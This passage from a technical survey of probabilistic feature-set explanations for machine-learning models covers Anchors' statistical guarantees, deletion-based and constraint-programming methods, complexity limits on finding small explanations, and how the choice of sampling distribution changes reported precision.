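A search that grows a single rule can't undo a bad early choice, so Anchors uses a beam search, which keeps the best B rules in each round and extends all of them. Among the rules that pass the precision test, it returns the one with the highest coverage, the probability that the rule applies to a random input. Adding a condition can't increase coverage, so the search can discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best valid rule so far. Ribeiro and colleagues set B = 10, τ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

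### Which guarantee covers the returned rule

The theorem behind KL-LUCB covers one round of selection. With probability at least 1−α, the rule KL-LUCB picks in that round has a precision within ε of the best candidate's. With the same probability, if KL-LUCB keeps a beam of B rules, the lowest precision among them is within ε of the lowest precision among the true best B.

This step accounts for both the number of candidates and the repeated looks. The software company Seldon's published implementation sets β to the logarithm of 405.5·K·t^1.1/α, plus the logarithm of that logarithm, where K is the number of candidates and t is the number of the current look. With 100 candidates, β starts at about 16, compared with 3 for a single test planned in advance.

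But a near-best choice in every round doesn't guarantee a near-best final rule. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when two binary features differ. Under uniform sampling, fixing either feature leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant one, so the selection step can meet its guarantee and still drop both features that matter. The tolerance is also generous, since with ε = 0.1 the search may select a rule with precision 0.86 over one with 0.95. And each round has an error probability of α, so with α = 0.05 the chance of at least one bad selection over five rounds may be as high as 25%.

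A user cares more that the returned rule has precision at least τ with probability at least 1−α. Anchors tests this requirement separately. The program keeps sampling while τ lies between the lower and upper bounds on a rule's precision. An ordinary 95% bound loses its 95% confidence under this stopping rule, and the program applies the rule to up to ten candidates per round. The theorem that Ribeiro and colleagues cite does not cover this test, and they give no other proof that the returned rule meets the requirement.

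In the final test in Seldon's code, the default beam width of 1 gives β = ln(1/α), with no correction for repeated looks. For wider beams, the code divides α by a number that grows with the beam width and the number of features, but it still uses the same β after every new batch of 100 draws. The counts also include draws that helped select the rule. The code accepts a rule if its estimated precision is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ − 0.05. For τ = 0.95, 97 agreements in 100 draws are enough, although the lower bound is only about 0.909.

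How often such certificates are false depends on the model and the candidates. The KL bound is somewhat conservative, which partly offsets the problem. Testing the returned rule on a fresh sample corrects for both the selection and the stopping. If the auditor draws 300 new completions and finds at most eight failures, the rule has a valid 95% certificate for a precision of 0.95. This adds little computation, since the search typically needs thousands of model runs.

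### How anchors performed

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year ("adult"), whether a released prisoner will be arrested again ("rcdv") and whether a loan will go bad ("lending"). They trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network on each dataset. They then computed anchors for one part of the data and applied them to a test set that neither the models nor the search had used.

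Average precision on the test set ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Two of the nine averages were below the 95% target, both on the rearrest data. This does not show that any certificate was false, because the certificates concern random completions and the test used real rows. An average can also hide individual rules that did badly. (Other researchers dispute how well the reported precision holds under a different sampling distribution.)

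Coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. The lowest figure was for the neural network on the rearrest data, where a typical rule applied to about one person in 90. Such a rule may be accurate, but a user can learn almost nothing from it about the model's predictions for anyone else.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new inputs, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". The students saw either anchors or explanations from LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers that approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of features. The study used the adult and rearrest data, as well as two pictures for a system that answers questions about pictures.

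| After one explanation | Adult | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with an anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| Correct with LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
| Attempted with an anchor | 43.1% | 24.6% | 31.9% | 27.3% |
| Attempted with LIME | 89.2% | 55.4% | 71.5% | 54.2% |

The students attempted fewer predictions with an anchor but were usually right, and they answered faster in all four tasks. However, after two explanations on the adult data, they were slightly less accurate with anchors (87.4%) than with LIME (89.9%). The study is good evidence that people can tell when a rule applies, which is harder with a weighted sum, but it didn't test the confidence level.

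Two anchors can also contradict each other by giving different predictions for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on the three tables and found such conflicts for every dataset and model. Both certificates can still be true when the rules conflict. The model gives only one output for each input, so at least one of the two rules fails on every input in the overlap. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same distribution, the overlap can be up to 5% of the sum of their coverages. A larger overlap would show that at least one certificate is wrong, and an auditor can check this without running the model again.

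Anchors is slow when each model run takes a long time. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) speeds it up by storing unfinished rules from earlier inputs. For a new input, it finds a similar earlier one, replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input, and continues the search from there. On sentiment predictions by the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For the other models in the main experiments, the speedup was 1.7 to 2.1 times. The rules for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

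The stored rule creates no new statistical problem, because it only changes where the search begins. The confidence setting is more worrying, because Yu and colleagues ran both programs with an allowed error probability of 0.6. By the definition in *MAnchors*, that means a stated confidence of only 40%. They describe 0.6 as the default for Anchors, but Ribeiro and colleagues report 0.05.

### Deleting features from a full set

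The algorithm in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* starts with all m features fixed, or with a smaller set already proved sufficient, and tries to drop each feature once, like the usual procedure for provable sets. But it drops a feature if the estimated precision of the remaining set is at least τ, without requiring a proof from a verifier.

Each estimate has tolerance ε and confidence level 1−α/m. There are at most m tests, so with probability at least 1−α every estimate is within ε of the true precision. The returned set is the last one whose estimate reached τ, so its precision is at least τ−ε. If the program never dropped anything, it returns the starting set, which has precision 1. The guarantee therefore covers the whole search:

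Pr[ prec(S) ≥ τ − ε ] ≥ 1 − α

Each feature gets one test with its own draws, so α needs to be divided only by m, even though there are 2^m possible sets. The number of draws is fixed before each test, so no correction for early stopping is needed. By Hoeffding's formula, a tolerance of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 draws for a single test, 1,444 for each of 34 tests and 2,071 for each of 784.

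A smaller tolerance requires many more draws. With τ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the final set is guaranteed a precision of only 0.90. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 0.94, but with 34 features it takes about 36,000 draws per test, or 1.2 million in total. An auditor who needs a certificate only for the final set could use rough estimates during the deletions, then test the result once on a fresh sample. This gives a tight bound with far fewer model runs, but no advance assurance that the search will end with a good set.

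The experiments used sampling for random forests on 17 datasets, with τ = 0.95. The sets shrank on all of them, and average precision was between 0.96 and 0.99. On "ionosphere", which has 34 features, provably sufficient sets had 21.5 features on average, while the probabilistic ones had 2.9, at a precision of 0.96. On "german", the average fell from 12.3 to 3.2. On "parity5+5", it fell only from 6.8 to 6.4, because a parity function depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. Releasing even one relevant feature makes both outputs equally likely, so no small set can have high precision.

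For binarized neural networks, the experiments used τ = 0.99 and replaced sampling with approximate model counting. The same division by m applies to the counter's error probability. On images of the digits 0 and 8, the average explanation fell from 28.8 to 10.1 pixels, though this was the pair with the 11 timeouts mentioned earlier. Across all seven pairs of digits, the provably sufficient sets averaged 19 to 30 pixels and the probabilistic ones 9 to 13. This is a large reduction in size for lowering the required precision by one percentage point, but the networks were small and the images black-and-white. The confidence guarantee does not rule out that a different order of deletions would have given even smaller sets.

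### One sample for every possible rule

A program can also draw a single sample at the start and make it large enough for every rule of the allowed size. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, do this for rules with at most k of d binary features. They count at most d^k such rules, so the correction for multiple testing adds k ln d to the logarithm in the sample size:

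N ≥ (2/ε²) · [ k ln d + ln(2/α) ]

For 60 features, rules of up to five, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 19,329 draws. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution satisfying given conditions, can then compare rules on this sample any number of times. The bound covers every rule the solver could return, so it still holds when the solver picks the best rule or is stopped early. If it is stopped early, the rule it returns may not be the best one.

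However, the bound limits how often a rule disagrees with the model over all inputs, whereas precision covers only the inputs to which the rule applies. On all other inputs, the rule predicts the opposite label. Under uniform sampling, a rule that fixes five binary features applies to only 1/32 of inputs, or about 3%. If it disagrees with the model on 3% of all inputs, it could be wrong almost everywhere it applies. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge this and state their guarantee only for the average over randomly drawn inputs to explain, so certifying a rule for one particular input still requires a separate sample.

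In Koriche and colleagues' experiments on neural networks for 25 datasets, rules of up to five features had an average failure rate below 20% on 20 datasets and below 10% on nine. The rates were lower than those of Anchors on every dataset. However, they measured failures on uniformly random inputs, whereas the original Anchors experiments on tables drew from real data. The searches used 1,000 samples. With 60 features, the average in these datasets, the formula gives a tolerance of about 0.22 for that sample size, so the theorem guarantees much less than the measured results. The solver reached or nearly reached its 60-second limit on most datasets, while Anchors took under a second.

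*Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, the 2026 paper by Koriche and colleagues, partly closes the gap between guarantees for the average input and guarantees for an individual one. Its explanations give weights to at most k features, so that the weighted sum reproduces the model's output on the input being explained. The paper proves that the failure rate among inputs with the same weighted sum is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the explanation's overall error, where σ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around the one being explained. For five features, the factor is 32 under uniform sampling (σ = 0), which matches the 1/32 above, and about 1.3 for σ = 3. The guarantee is therefore useful for a particular input if the user wants to know about inputs close to it. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

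Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for one feature set that explains the model as a whole rather than its output on a single input. They score a set by repeatedly drawing a random input and a completion of it, and measuring how often the model gives both the same output. With probability at least 1−α, their algorithm returns a set of at most k features whose score is within ε of the best possible. Neither Anchors nor the deletion algorithm has such a guarantee.

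The algorithm breaks the model into components, each of which depends on a group of features, and searches for the large ones. The squared sizes of all the components add up to 1, so only a limited number can be large. This number limits in advance how many estimates the search can make, and each estimate gets an equal share of α. Two features that matter only in combination have a large component of their own, so the algorithm can find pairs that a search adding one feature at a time would miss. In experiments on neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than a greedy search, especially for larger k.

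The method requires independent features, and its running time rises steeply with k. Its score is also an average over all inputs, so a feature set that explains a bank's model well overall may still explain it poorly for one customer.

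## Whether the explanation found is a small one

An auditor who certifies a feature set shows that its precision is probably at least τ. Sampling mostly can't show that every smaller set has a precision below τ, though readers tend to assume this too. If the certified set has five of 60 features, the auditor would have to show this for each of 523,686 smaller sets. For a ten-pixel explanation of a 784-pixel digit, there are about 3 × 10^20 smaller sets.

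Adding features to an exactly sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so if we can't remove any single feature, we can't remove any group of features either. We therefore only need to test removing features one at a time. This isn't enough for thresholds below 1, because a smaller set can have a higher precision than a larger one.

### Why fixing a feature can lower the precision

In the five-feature model, {1} has precision 1/2, but {1, 2} has only 3/8. When feature 2 is free, it is 0 in half of the completions and 1 in the other half. The output stays the same in 3/8 of the first half and 5/8 of the second, which averages 1/2. Fixing feature 2 at its original value, 0, leaves only the first half, so the precision drops to 3/8.

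Precision is non-monotone, meaning it can go up or down as the set of fixed features grows. Fixing a feature replaces an average with one of its terms, and that term may be below the average. Exact sufficiency doesn't have this problem, because if the average is 1, every term must be 1.

### Three kinds of minimal set

Non-monotonicity separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- A τ-sufficient set is locally minimal if removing any one feature takes its precision below τ.
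- It is subset-minimal if no proper subset is τ-sufficient, however many features we remove at once.
- It has minimum size if no τ-sufficient set of any kind has fewer features.

Every minimum-size set is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal set is locally minimal, but neither statement holds in reverse.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues give an example of the first gap in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022). Their tree has three binary features and outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the precision is 1 with all three features fixed, 1/2 with one or two fixed, and 5/8 with none fixed. At a threshold of τ = 5/8, a program that removes one feature at a time returns all three features, because removing any one of them lowers the precision to 1/2, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

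The five-feature model shows the second gap. At τ = 1/2, the set {3, 4} just passes, and its subsets {3}, {4} and the empty set all fail, so it is subset-minimal. But {1} also passes and is half the size. The difference can be much larger. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a model can have one sufficient set with a single feature and another, subset-minimal set with all the other features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1 or if features 2 to 1,000 are all 1. When every feature is 1, {1} and the set of the other 999 features are both sufficient and subset-minimal.

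The deletion algorithm, which tries to drop each feature once, can return an explanation that isn't even locally minimal. In the five-feature model with τ = 1/2, suppose it tries the features in the order 4, 3, 1, 2, 5. It drops feature 4 but keeps feature 3, because {1, 2, 5} has precision 1/4. It later drops features 2 and 5, whose values work against the output, and returns {1, 3}. Feature 3 could now be dropped too, but the algorithm doesn't test it again. Restarting after every removal fixes this. With 34 features, restarting may require 595 tests instead of 34, which raises the draws per test from 1,444 to 2,016 for a tolerance of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

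Sampling error also weakens the claim of minimality. A program keeps a feature when the estimated precision without it is below τ, so the true precision is only known to be below τ + ε. With τ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, that bound is 1, so the program has shown only that the set without the feature is not fully sufficient. The smaller set may still reach 0.95. Bassan and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep minimality guarantees under approximation error.

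In practice, locally minimal sets are often close to the best possible. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* cites experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets were subset-minimal. In its own comparison, on trees for eight datasets with τ = 0.9, their average size differed from the true minimum by at most 0.2 features. On one dataset the sampled sets were slightly smaller than the "minimum", probably because sampling error let through some sets with a precision just below 0.9. The comparison was possible only because solvers can find the true minimum for such trees, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for large neural networks.

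### What no efficient search can guarantee

Wäldchen and colleagues studied Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. ReLU networks of about the same size can simulate these circuits, so the results also apply to neural networks. Deciding whether a circuit has a τ-sufficient set of at most k features is complete for the class NP^PP, for any fixed τ strictly between 0 and 1. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any PP problem in one step.

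The two parts of the name NP^PP correspond to two difficulties: computing the precision of one set (PP) and choosing among all the sets (NP). Sampling removes most of the first difficulty, since it has trouble only with precisions very close to τ. The search remains hard even if the program is allowed to misjudge sets with those precisions. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^α of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any constant below 1. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of d.

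Finding a small set is hard even for a decision tree, where a program can compute any set's precision exactly by adding up the shares of completions that reach each leaf. Arenas and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimum-size sets for decision trees, whichever τ we fix, or subset-minimal sets when τ is part of the input. The second result is more surprising, because for τ = 1 removing features one at a time quickly finds a subset-minimal set. They also identify exceptions. For example, subset-minimal sets are easy to find for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

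Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, rules out good approximations for trees too. For any small ε, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases for a tree with n features:

- Some set of at most n^ε features has precision at least 1 − ε.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features has a precision of even ε.

When n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, ten features give a precision of 75% in the first case. In the second, no set of fewer than 9,990 features reaches 25%. The theorem assumes that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, has no quasi-polynomial algorithm. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. A quasi-polynomial algorithm is one whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial.

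These are worst-case results about models built to be difficult, so they don't conflict with the good measurements on ordinary trees. But they mean that a general-purpose explainer can't be proven to give explanations that are nearly as short as possible.

The size of the smallest explanation is also sensitive to the threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any two thresholds up to 1, however close, there are linear models whose smallest explanation is larger at the higher threshold by a factor that grows almost as fast as √d. A model whose smallest explanation has three features at τ = 0.95 may therefore need many more at 0.951.

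### Linear models: rank, search and sample

For linear models with binary features, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the search over subsets. Their algorithm gives each feature a score, which is its weight with the sign adjusted so that a positive score means the feature's current value supports the output:

s_i = w_i · (2x_i − 1) · (2f(x) − 1)

In the five-feature model, the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Under uniform sampling, a free feature takes the opposite value half the time, and the weighted sum then moves against the output by its score s_i. Freeing the features with the highest scores is therefore the most damaging, so the best set of any given size keeps those features fixed.

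| Features fixed | Score of the last one added | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 1 |
| all five | −1 | 1 |

Precision never falls as features are added in this order, because features with negative scores come last, when precision is already 1. The smallest τ-sufficient set is therefore the first in the list to reach τ. A binary search finds it by testing the middle of the list and discarding half each time, so 1,000 features take about ten tests instead of 2^1000.

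Each test compares an estimated precision with the threshold, and sampling makes this comparison unreliable when the two are nearly equal. The algorithm therefore uses a random threshold τ*, drawn between τ − ε and τ + ε. The proof allows a margin of εα/log d on each side of a precision, which covers a share α/log d of the range of thresholds. This share is the risk that τ* falls within the margin in one test, and over about log d tests the risks add up to α. If τ* falls outside all the margins, estimates with an error of at most εα/log d give the right answer to every comparison.

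The running time is proportional to d/(ε²α²), apart from logarithmic factors. The α² is unusual because extra confidence normally requires few extra draws. Here, making α ten times smaller also makes the margin ten times smaller, which multiplies the number of draws by about a hundred. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the algorithm's formula gives about 300 million draws per test, and Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that this setting already takes a lot of computation.

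The theorem is correct, but its proof has a gap. The proof adds up the risks as if the tested precisions didn't depend on τ*, but a binary search converges on τ* and ends by testing the precisions on either side of it. With enough features of similar weight, those two precisions are always inside the margin. A simpler proof uses the fact that precision rises strictly along the ranking until it reaches 1, because if releasing the top remaining feature could never change the output, releasing lower-ranked ones couldn't either. So if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the search ends at a set that is the smallest for some threshold within ε of τ, which proves the theorem. This proof doesn't need a random threshold, and the example above then takes about 380 draws per test.

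The ranking depends on the sampling distribution. Suppose one feature has a large weight but keeps its original value in 99% of draws, while another has a smaller weight and changes half the time. Fixing the second feature may raise the precision more than fixing the first. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open both this case and that of features with more than two values. They prove that, for linear models with independent features, every locally minimal set is subset-minimal, even if the features have different probabilities. Deletion with restarts therefore gives a stronger result for these models than for trees.

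### Averaging over inputs restores monotonicity

A global τ-sufficient set is a set of features that explains a model rather than one output. Its global precision must be at least τ. Global precision is the probability that a random input keeps its output when the features outside the set are resampled, and Koriche and Bounia's algorithm estimates it. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature to the set never lowers its global precision, for any distribution.

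The five-feature model shows why. Among inputs in which feature 1 is 1, half get output 1, so if only feature 1 is fixed, a random input and a random completion of it get the same output with probability 1/2. Suppose feature 2 is fixed as well. Among the inputs where it is 0, 3/8 get output 1 and 5/8 get output 0. Precision is therefore 3/8 for inputs with output 1 and 5/8 for inputs with output 0, and the average is (3/8)² + (5/8)², or about 0.53. The average is the same when feature 2 is 1. It rises above 1/2 because fixing feature 2 increases precision for most inputs, although it lowers precision for the rest.

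Because of this monotonicity, removing features one at a time until no more can be removed always produces a subset-minimal global set. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, a program can compute the global precision exactly by running the model on every row and comparing the outputs of rows that agree on S. Bassan and colleagues conclude that finding a subset-minimal global set takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. For a single input, the corresponding problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset.

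The exactness applies to the dataset, not to the population it came from. If few rows agree on the fixed features, a set can score well merely by telling the rows apart. At the extreme, a column of unique account numbers has a global precision of 1 because each row matches only itself.

Finding the smallest explanation is harder. When the features are independent, global precision is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a large set as to a smaller set inside it. Bassan and colleagues use this to bound how much larger than the minimum an explanation can be when a search builds it one feature at a time. The bound varies with how strongly the features' contributions depend on one another. It gives no useful guarantee for a parity function, in which no feature contributes anything until all the others are fixed.

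### Small compared with the average

Blanc and colleagues get a guarantee for individual inputs by relaxing two requirements. They compare the explanation's size with the model's average certificate size C, the size of the smallest exactly sufficient set averaged over all inputs, and they let the algorithm fail on a small share η of inputs. The algorithm then returns a set whose size is bounded by a polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/η, where ε is the explanation's allowed failure rate. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of features. The hardness results don't apply because they concern the smallest set for a particular input, which may be unusually hard.

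Blanc and colleagues' algorithm adds one feature at a time, as Anchors does, but chooses it using noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each free feature is redrawn with some small probability. When the output depends only on whether two features differ, precision does not help Anchors choose, so it may add every irrelevant feature first. In this example, if each free feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the output changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features reduces this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect, so noise sensitivity distinguishes relevant features from irrelevant ones. At the end, the algorithm samples completions to check the set's precision and returns nothing if the set fails.

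This theorem is striking, but its limit on size is not yet useful. Ignoring constants, the bounds in the proof combine to C^6/(ε^30 η^27). With ε = η = 0.1, that exceeds 10^57 features, which is more than any real model has. The proof also requires binary features and uniform sampling. Measuring noise sensitivity may still be a good way to search for explanations, since the final check doesn't depend on the size bound.

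### What the left-out features may still do

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who has a high income or is a citizen, and an applicant meets both conditions. The sets {income} and {citizenship} are each fully sufficient and as small as possible. An explanation that names only income is correct, but if the applicant earned less, the model would still approve them because of their citizenship. A feature left out of a certified set may therefore still affect the model's decisions. To find out whether a sensitive feature appears in at least one subset-minimal explanation, an auditor has to solve what Izza and colleagues call the feature membership problem. This is hard in general, but efficient methods exist for some kinds of model.

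The certificate does limit the combined effect of the left-out features when they vary at random. If τ = 0.95, redrawing all of them changes the output at most 5% of the time. For independent, uniformly drawn binary features, this also gives a weak bound on each one separately. The overall rate of changed outputs is the average of the rates with a given feature fixed at 0 and at 1, so neither rate can exceed 10%. Fixing two left-out features at chosen values could raise the rate to 20%, and with five the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

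A stronger conclusion needs a global set with τ = 1. Bassan and colleagues note that each model has only one such subset-minimal set, and that the features outside it are strictly redundant, meaning they do not affect the output for any input. The set may well contain nearly every feature. Below τ = 1, the subset-minimal set is no longer unique. In a majority vote among 21 equally weighted features, for example, every set of ten has the same global precision, so at that threshold there are 352,716 equally good explanations, and each feature is missing from more than half of them.

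## The distribution from which the other features are drawn

Every precision given so far for the five-feature model assumes that each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the model does not require this. For the set {1, 3}, the output changes only if features 2, 4 and 5 are 0, 0 and 1. Under uniform sampling, this combination occurs one time in eight, so the precision is 0.875. If each of the three features independently takes its value in this combination with probability 0.9, the output changes with probability 0.9³ and the precision drops to 0.271. If that probability is 0.1 instead, the precision is 0.999. An auditor can therefore give the set any precision from 0 to 1 by adjusting these probabilities, without changing the model.

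A statement such as "this set has precision 0.95" is therefore incomplete without the sampling distribution. Only a fully sufficient set such as {1, 3, 4} has the same precision, 1, under every distribution.

### Ways to fill in the free features

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists the ways explanation methods replace features. To compare the main ones on {1, 3}, suppose we have 100 rows of past data. Features 2, 4 and 5 have the damaging values, (0, 0, 1), in 60 rows. They have the values (0, 1, 1) in 20 rows and (1, 1, 0) in the other 20. Only 20 rows match the explained input on features 1 and 3. Of these, one has the damaging values, ten have (0, 1, 1) and nine have (1, 1, 0).

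| Sampling distribution | Where the free values come from | Precision of {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All combinations, with equal probability | 0.875 |
| Independent | Each feature's own frequencies in the data | 0.616 |
| Whole rows | One random row of the data | 0.40 |
| Conditional | Rows that match the fixed features | 0.95 |
| Constant baseline | A preset value, here 0 for every feature | 1 |

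When the features are drawn independently, the failure rate is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, because feature 2 is 0 in 80 of the 100 rows, feature 4 is 0 in 60 and feature 5 is 1 in 80. Whole-row sampling preserves the relations among the free features but not their relations to the fixed ones. With τ = 0.95, the set just passes under conditional sampling but falls far short under whole-row sampling.

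With a constant baseline, there is only one completion, so the precision is either 0 or 1. Running the model once shows which, so no confidence level is needed, but the auditor learns nothing about other completions. Masking is similar, but it gives the free features a "missing" marker instead of an ordinary value. It suits language models trained with such markers, but the five-feature model has none.

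Differences on real images can be just as large. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) tested the pixel sets that Anchors found for handwritten digits, which covered about 9% of each image. The sets kept the output for 91.1% of the test images when the other pixels took uniformly random values, but for only 16.1% when the other pixels were all zero. The highest figure, 97.5%, came from a test in which an attack searched for the most damaging values. However, that test let each of the other pixels move by at most 0.12, so it covered a much smaller range of completions, and the attack may have missed values in that range that would change the output.

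Conditional sampling tests the model on realistic inputs that share the fixed values, but it can give high precision to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a bank's model depends only on income, and nearly everyone in one postcode has a high income. Under conditional sampling, {postcode} has high precision for an applicant who lives there, although changing the postcode would never change the decision. Under uniform or whole-row sampling, fixing the postcode gives no higher precision than fixing nothing. Either of these is therefore better for an auditor who wants to know which features drive the model, while conditional sampling is more useful for predicting decisions about real applicants.

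### What Anchors actually samples

The distribution can vary even within one method. Ribeiro and colleagues define precision with a conditional distribution, but for tables they describe fixing the rule's conditions and sampling the rest of the row as a whole. The sampler in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* draws random training rows and overwrites only the columns that the rule mentions. In the census data, it can therefore write "relationship = husband" into the row of a woman who has never married. This sampler uses the whole-row distribution from the table above, which gave 0.40, while conditional sampling gave 0.95.

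For text, Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing free words with similar words of the same grammatical type. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the official code instead replaces them with a marker for unknown words by default. Seldon's documentation describes both options and a third, in which a language model proposes the replacements. In its examples, each free word has a 0.5 probability of being replaced.

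The probability of changing each free word can strongly affect the precision. Suppose a model's output changes exactly when three particular free words all change. With a probability of 0.5 per word, this happens in one draw out of eight, so the precision is 0.875. With a probability of 0.2, the precision is 0.992. The same fixed words then pass a threshold of 0.95 that they failed before, because the samples stay closer to the original sentence.

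For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the fixed regions and paste another picture over the rest. They call this distribution "quite unrealistic" and the resulting images bizarre, but still find them informative. An image network classified pictures as a beagle with over 90% confidence even when the dog had no legs, was underwater or had a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn against using such perturbations to compare explanations across images.

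### An audit of Anchors by model counting

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked how well the precision that Anchors reports holds over all combinations of feature values. They trained binarized neural networks on the three tables from the original Anchors experiments. The networks had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formulas that encoded them had 21,000 to 75,000 variables.

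Anchors searched for a rule with τ = 0.95 for each of 300 random test inputs per table. The precision it reported averaged more than 0.99. Narodytska and colleagues then used ApproxMC to estimate each rule's precision under uniform sampling, as a ratio of two approximate counts. They repeated this within a neighbourhood of the explained input, where at most half of the free features differ from their original values.

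| Data | Mean discrepancy, all combinations | Mean discrepancy, near the input |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

If Anchors' figure was always the higher one, the rules for the adult data had an average precision of about 0.65 over all combinations. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors can report unrealistically high precision. But Anchors drew its completions from data, whereas the counter weighted every combination equally, so the two figures may measure precision over different distributions.

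Most of the gap on the adult data must come from the change of distribution, because unlucky draws can't account for a gap this large. A rule whose precision was 0.65 under the distribution that Anchors sampled would have less than one chance in a trillion of agreeing on 97 of 100 draws. The search tests many rules and checks each one repeatedly, which raises the error rate, but not by nearly that much.

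Narodytska and colleagues defend the uniform count by saying that any combination of these features is plausible. This is hard to accept for a table with separate columns for sex, marital status and relationship. The neighbourhood test doesn't solve the problem, because it also weights its inputs equally. With ten free features of five values each, about 81% of the inputs in such a neighbourhood differ in exactly five features, the maximum allowed, and many of those will be as implausible as those in the uniform count.

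A later measurement gave a similar result for the adult data. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) scored Anchors' rules under a conditional distribution learned from data. The rules had an average precision of 0.98 on a reduced version of the adult table, but only 0.66 on images of the digits 3 and 5, against a target of 0.95. The models were boosted decision trees, so this doesn't repeat the audit, but it suggests that Anchors' precision figures are about right for realistic rows of that table and far too high for realistic digits.

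The charge of overoptimism is still fair in one respect. Seldon's documentation says that, as long as the anchor holds, the prediction should stay the same "regardless of the values of the features not present in the anchor". Someone who believes this will apply the 0.99 figure to any combination of those values, and the audit shows that the figure is badly wrong for that use.

The audit's own guarantee is loose. Narodytska and colleagues ran the counter with a tolerance of 0.8 and a confidence level of 80%, so each count is guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.8. The precision is a ratio of two counts, so it can be off by a factor of 3.24. An estimate of 0.65 is then compatible with any true precision from 0.2 to 1, and the confidence for the pair is only 60%. They reply that these settings are standard and that earlier studies measured a typical error of about 0.037, which matched their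 own preliminary tests. With errors of that size, the true precision could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70, so the result for the adult data stands. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the counter's past accuracy rather than its guarantee. Narodytska and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary sampling would have been very efficient for the count over all combinations, so they had an alternative to the loose settings for that count.

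### Learning a realistic distribution

One way to avoid impossible completions is to specify which inputs are possible. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black-Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) lets the user do this with logical constraints, and guarantees that the samples follow the chosen distribution. A rule such as "every husband is married" is easy to state, but nobody knows how to write down what makes an image look like a photograph, so *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model to fill in the free parts.

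Wang and colleagues also learn the distribution from data, but they use a probabilistic circuit, a kind of model that allows exact calculation. It builds a complicated distribution by adding and multiplying simple ones, in a structure that makes it quick to compute how likely some features are given others. It can also draw completions conditional on the fixed features, at about 10,000 per second in their digit experiments. An older name for the precision under such a conditional distribution is the same-decision probability.

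Since this probability is hard to compute exactly, Wang and colleagues work with the model's average score over the completions instead. For decision forests and a probabilistic circuit, a program can compute that average efficiently. Let T be the score needed to keep the output, U an upper limit on the score with the chosen features fixed, and E the average score. Completions that change the output score less than T, and the others score at most U. If p is the precision, then

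E < T(1 − p) + U·p, which gives p > (E − T) / (U − T)

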